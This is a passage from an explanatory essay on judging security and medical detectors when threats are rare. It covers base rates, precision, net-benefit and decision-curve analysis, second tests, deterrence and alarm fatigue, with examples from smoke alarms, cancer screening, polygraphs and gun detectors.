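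Tests of security software should also use cases newer than the training data, with threats and benign cases in realistic proportions, as *TESSERACT* recommends. If the true base rate is unknown, testers can report precision over a range of plausible base rates, as Abbasi and colleagues did for hijacked agents. Suppose a detector catches 360 of 400 planted threats and raises 15 false alarms in 300,000 independent benign cases. Its false positive rate is 5 in 100,000, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 8.2.

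| Base rate | Precision at the measured rate | Range, from the margin of error in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 92–97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 64% | 52–76% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 10–24% |

A buyer can find the table row that fits the site and see how much the answer would change if the guess about the site were wrong. Huang and colleagues recommend publishing the base rate, sensitivity, false positive rate and share of false entries with any dataset that a detector has assembled. They also recommend reporting the average size of the false entries relative to the real ones, because a few large errors can distort later research more than many small ones.

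Hard benign cases need to be scored separately from ordinary ones, because a combined error rate doesn't show how a detector performs on either group. In the fingerprint study, the researchers searched the FBI's records of 58 million people for similar prints from different fingers. Examiners wrongly matched six of the 4,083 non-matching pairs that they judged good enough to identify. NIST says that such an experiment shows how well skilled examiners handle difficult cases, and that the rate may not apply to ordinary casework.

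With separate scores, each site can also calculate its own false positive rate by weighting the scores according to how often look-alikes occur there. Suppose 1 benign scene in 100 contains something shaped like a gun. If these scenes are to add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the overall rate, the detector must wrongly flag no more than 1 in 1,000 of them. By the rule of three, a developer can show this by testing 3,000 varied look-alikes with no false alarms, whereas a random sample would need 300,000 scenes to include that many. Ordinary scenes still need a long test, which silent running can provide without staged objects.

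## When is a detector worth using if most of its alarms are false?

If a buyer works out that only 15% of a detector's alarms would be real, that doesn't settle whether to use it, because people willingly rely on warnings that are usually false.

Smoke alarms are a familiar example. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) cites a 2010 poll of people whose alarm had sounded in the past year. Only 5% said the latest alarm had alerted them to a real fire, while 63% said ordinary cooking, smoking or steam had set it off. Yet in reported home fires between 2012 and 2016, 5.7 people died per 1,000 fires where a smoke alarm sounded, compared with 12.3 per 1,000 where none did. The gap overstates the alarms' benefit because some alarms call the fire department automatically, which adds many small fires to the first group. The figures also leave out fires that residents put out early and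 never reported.

A false alarm uses more resources when it brings out a fire engine, but fire departments still respond. False alarms made up 8.0% of American fire departments' responses in 2024 and fires 3.7%, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics*. Lance Harris, a fire chief in Illinois, told the Daily Herald that he would rather have an accidental alarm than a system that fails when needed. He added that a false alarm usually alerts the building's owner to something that needs fixing.

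Cancer screening also produces mostly false alarms. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about seven in ten of the women recalled for more tests didn't have cancer. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection*, a study of a blood test, uses 1% to 30% as the range of risk at which doctors would typically consider further checks. The average risk among the women recalled in the trial was near the top of that range.

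In each case, the check is quick or fairly safe, and a miss can be fatal. A resident needs a few seconds to see that burning toast set off the smoke alarm. The argument for tolerating false alarms weakens when the check itself does harm, or when finding the threat doesn't prevent the damage.

### Net benefit

Let *p* be the precision, *B* the benefit of catching a threat and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding to the alarms is worthwhile on average if

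$$pB > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

This is the same comparison of costs that sets the best threshold, applied here to all the alarms together. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned it into a score for medical tests called *net benefit*. If *N* is the number of people tested and $p_t$ is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act, then

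$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The last fraction is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a catch. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven sick people in every 100 tested, with no false alarms.

In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (2016), Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg suggest finding $p_t$ by asking a doctor how many procedures are worth doing to find one case. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer has a $p_t$ of 10%, which implies that missing the cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Their example urologist thinks nobody with a risk below 5% should have a biopsy, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting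 decision curve analysis* (2019), they note that a much lower threshold could be reasonable for skin cancer, because the biopsy is safer.

### A bag check and an armed response

The detector in the first table of counts examines 100,000 cases, catches 90 of 100 threats and raises 999 false alarms. Suppose the threats are guns and a school guard spends two minutes checking a bag after each alarm. If the school would accept 500 such checks to find one gun, the break-even precision is 0.2%, and the detector's actual precision is 8%. The net benefit, in units of guns caught, is 90 − 999/499, or 88.

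Now suppose each alarm brings armed police, and the school would accept at most ten such responses for each real gun. The break-even precision is 10%, and the net benefit is 90 − 999/9, or −21, so by its own values the school would be better off without the detector.

The likelihood-ratio bound leads to the same conclusion if the break-even precision replaces the usual target of 50%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of at least 2 to justify a bag check and at least 111 to justify an armed response. This detector's ratio is 90, so its alarms justify a bag check but not an armed response.

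These calculations assume that a guard with a bag check stops as many guns as the police would, which is doubtful. If the guard stopped only a third as many, the break-even precision would rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, still far below 8%. But a response that prevents nothing, such as a fraud warning that arrives too late, has no benefit however precise the detector is.

Even if responding to a detector's alarms is worthwhile on average, responding to the lowest-scoring ones may not be.

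How many false alarms a detection is worth is a judgment, and some people doubt that anyone can make it sensibly. The National Research Council advised against a formal cost-benefit calculation for polygraph screening because it saw no scientific way to weigh lower morale at a laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. It wanted elected officials or their appointees to decide after seeing the likely numbers of errors.

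Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody has to agree on one figure. A *decision curve* plots net benefit over every exchange rate that a reasonable person might choose, and a test with the highest net benefit across the whole range is a good choice for all of them. They also argue that a doctor who can't say whether a 40% risk is high or low can't use a risk score. The reply works well when opinions differ by a factor of four, as they do between risks of 5% and 20%. Opinions about armed police in schools may differ much more, and the curve would then show only that whether the detector is worth using depends on people's values.

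The formula can also account for the burden of the test itself. This burden is 1 divided by the largest number of people one would test to find one case if the test were perfect, so someone who would do at most 30 MRI scans subtracts 1/30 from the net benefit. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a perfect detector has to examine 1,000 cases to find one threat, so anyone who thinks that is too many should reject every detector. London's police scanned about 3,200 faces for each arrest in the year to September 2025. Anyone who would accept at most 1,000 scans per arrest should oppose the system, even though 99.5% of its alerts were correct.

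### A second test

The usual remedy for low precision is to test the flagged cases again. If an independent second test has the same error rates, it flags 81 of the 90 real threats and about 10 of the 999 false alarms. Precision rises from 8% to 89%, but the second test misses nine real threats that the first one caught.

That gain depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If the second test also flags half of the first test's false alarms, about 500 remain and precision is only 14%. Much smaller overlaps also lower precision a lot, to 62% if the second test flags 5% of those false alarms and 45% if it flags 10%.

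The table compares these options with raising the detector's threshold. In the two-curve model, a stricter threshold that cuts the false positive rate to 0.1% also lowers sensitivity to 70%. The last two columns give the net benefit, measured in guns caught, using the school's exchange rates.

| Cases that get a response | Real | False | Net benefit with bag checks | Net benefit with armed police |
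|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alarm | 90 | 999 | 88 | −21 |
| Alarms above a stricter threshold | 70 | 100 | 70 | 59 |
| Alarms that an independent test confirms | 81 | 10 | 81 | 80 |
| Alarms that a test with half the same mistakes confirms | 81 | 500 | 80 | 25 |

If the school responds to alarms by sending armed police, the independent second test is by far the best choice. But if the second test shares half of the first one's mistakes, raising the threshold is better. For bag checks, the extra filters make things worse, because a false alarm does so little harm that avoiding it doesn't justify missing even one more gun.

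Vickers and colleagues (2016) give a medical example in which a second test can do harm. Of 100 men with a raised PSA, 25 have an aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. Each strategy's score is the number of aggressive cancers found minus a penalty for unnecessary biopsies. If a doctor would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer, the penalty is 1/9 per unnecessary biopsy. Biopsying only the men with a high marker then scores 22 − 50/9, or 16.4, and biopsying every man scores 25 − 75/9, or 16.7. If the doctor would do at most five, the penalty is 1/4, and using the marker scores higher, 9.5 to 6.3.

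A developer can measure how often two tests raise the same false alarms by running the second test on the first one's false alarms. Two programs that examine the same camera footage will probably make many of the same mistakes. A metal detector is less likely to share them. Similarly, a good check on a suspicious voice is to call the supposed speaker at a known phone number.

The same problem arises when a developer combines several warning signs in one system. Ho and colleagues propose three signs of a fraudulent call: the caller lacks the authority they claim, the conversation departs from normal procedure, and the caller applies pressure. A caller who refuses to let the victim check their identity can set off all three at once, so Ho and colleagues treat the signs as overlapping evidence instead of adding them into a score.

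### Looking where threats are more common

Another way to improve precision is to test only the cases most likely to be threats. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cases contain 60 of the 100 threats. Testing only those 5,000 produces 54 real alarms and about 49 false ones, a precision of 52%, but the detector never examines the other 40 threats. Picking the 5,000 at random would reduce both kinds of alarm and leave precision at 8%.

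Organizations sometimes confuse groups where threats are more likely with groups where threats would do more damage. After the Hanssen spy case, a commission led by former FBI director William Webster recommended polygraph tests only for staff who might pose the greatest risk to national security. It thought this would minimize the risk of false positives. The National Research Council objected that testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms but doesn't make any one alarm more likely to be true.

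That objection is right if the selected staff are no more likely than others to be spies. Even so, a spy with access to the most sensitive secrets does more harm, so lower precision is acceptable in catching one. Checking only large money transfers, as Ho and colleagues suggest, could help in both ways, because fraudsters presumably prefer large transfers and each fraud caught would prevent a larger loss.

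The Council also described cases between ordinary screening and a criminal investigation, such as finding members of Al Qaeda among detainees captured in Afghanistan. A sizable share of the detainees might have been members. Interrogators could also ask about things that few outsiders would know, such as the layout of training camps, which might make the test more accurate.

### Waiting for another alarm

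Security staff who monitor a computer network can let a suspicious user continue and see whether the detector raises another alarm. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is an intruder, and each day the detector flags 90% of intruders and 1% of other users. After one alarm, the chance that the user is an intruder is 8%. A second alarm the next day raises it to 89%, while a day without one lowers it to 0.9%.

If every response waits for that second alarm, about 989 of the 999 innocent users are not interrupted. But all 90 flagged intruders get another day inside the network, and nine of them set off no alarm on the second day. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a day of intrusion does little harm and locking out a legitimate user does a lot. Waiting also requires the detector's mistakes to vary from day to day, because an employee who copies large files every night will set off the alarm every night.

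*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long it is best to wait before acting on an alarm. The exact answer is hard to use in practice, so the paper derives a simpler, short-sighted rule. In simulations, that rule did better than acting on the probability from Bayes' rule or acting after a fixed number of alarms. Hammar and Stadler (2021) treat the same decision as a problem of when to stop, in which a defender must keep a service running while watching for an attack.

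These results come from models and simulations, and to apply them a company would need to know how quickly intruders do damage. Waiting makes little sense when the threat is a gun in a corridor, because the harm may come within seconds.

### Deterrence and false reassurance

A detector may deter attacks as well as catch them. If people expect to be caught, fewer try, and precision falls because there are fewer real attacks to detect. Suppose 100 people would have brought a gun, but 90 of them leave it at home because of the detector. It catches nine of the other ten and still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 0.9%. Only one gun gets through, compared with ten if the detector deterred nobody.

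Anyone can defend a detector that finds nothing by claiming that it works as a deterrent, so that claim needs evidence, such as a comparison with similar places that have no detector. The National Research Council found strikingly little research on what strengthens or weakens the deterrent effect of polygraph screening. It expected deterrence to be stronger when people are unsure how strict the test is, and to weaken if everyone knows that nobody fails the test.

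*The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* models companies and hackers who respond to each other. In the model, a detector benefits the company only if it catches more than a critical share of hackers, and the benefit comes from deterring them rather than from the extra detection itself. The critical share depends on what hackers gain from breaking in and what it costs them. A detector that catches a smaller share encourages hackers and leaves the company worse off than with no detector, unless the company changes the detector's settings.

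A weak detector can make things worse by giving false reassurance. The National Research Council warned against relaxing other precautions because staff have passed a polygraph, since hardly anyone is a spy to begin with and passing makes it only slightly less likely. Suppose other precautions catch 40 of 100 spies. The agency adds a polygraph that catches 25 of the 100, and officials then relax the other precautions enough to halve their catch rate. Those precautions now catch only 15 of the remaining 75 spies, so the agency still catches 40 in total but also has the polygraph's false alarms.

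### Who gets the false alarms

Net benefit adds up false alarms no matter who they affect. In the example below, 1 person in 1,000 in each group is a threat, and the detector catches 90% of them. Its false positive rate is 1% overall but six times as high in the smaller group.

| | People | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision | Net benefit with armed police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
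| Smaller group | 20,000 | 3% | 18 | 599 | 3% | −49 |
| Larger group | 80,000 | 0.5% | 72 | 400 | 15% | 28 |

With a break-even precision of 10%, armed responses are justified for the larger group but clearly not for the smaller one. A buyer who sees only the overall precision of 8% can't tell that precision differs between the groups. In a school with students from both groups, the total benefit could exceed the total harm even though the smaller group bore most of the harm from false alarms.

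The burden of false alarms can also fall unevenly. If a detector flags a random 1% of harmless students each day, about 84% of them will have at least one false alarm in a 180-day school year. If it flags the same 1% every day because of what they carry, the total number of false alarms is the same, but those few students are searched every morning.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. The boys outside Kenwood High School were handcuffed. The Webster Commission described several hundred unresolved polygraph cases at the CIA in which the officers were in effect suspended, sometimes for years. It recommended that the FBI never punish anyone on the polygraph result alone. The National Research Council pointed out that a false alarm usually does less harm when the person is applying for a job than when a laboratory has already trained them, though the harm to a rejected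 applicant may still be serious.

### Alarms that people stop answering

The net benefits above hold only if someone responds to every alarm. Axelsson doubted that security officers would keep doing so, and smoke alarms provide some evidence for his doubt.

In the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), about 99% of American households had a smoke alarm, but 16% had no working smoke or carbon monoxide alarm. According to Ahrens, people often disconnect alarms because of unwanted soundings, and NIST warns that nuisance alarms lead people to switch them off. In reported fires where an alarm should have sounded but didn't, the battery was missing or disconnected 43% of the time. A missing battery doesn't show why someone removed it, so these figures can't measure how much of the problem false alarms cause.

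There is less evidence that people hear a smoke alarm and ignore it. In 11–12% of home fires in England, the alarm sounded but was not how anyone learned of the fire, usually because somebody had already noticed it. Occupants failed to respond to the alarm in 13% of these fires, or about 1.5% of all home fires.

If staff start to ignore a detector, a less sensitive setting can catch more threats. Suppose guards answer only half of 1,089 alarms. They catch 45 of the 100 threats. A stricter threshold produces 170 alarms, 70 of them real, and guards who answer nine in ten catch 63 threats. These response rates are invented, and a buyer would have to measure the real ones on site, for example by planting test threats.

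A detector that better distinguishes threats from harmless events can raise fewer false alarms without missing more threats. The latest US standard for smoke alarms, in force since June 2024, is the first to include a test for nuisance alarms. To pass, a device must resist false alarms from cooking smoke and still sound within three minutes of polyurethane foam catching fire.
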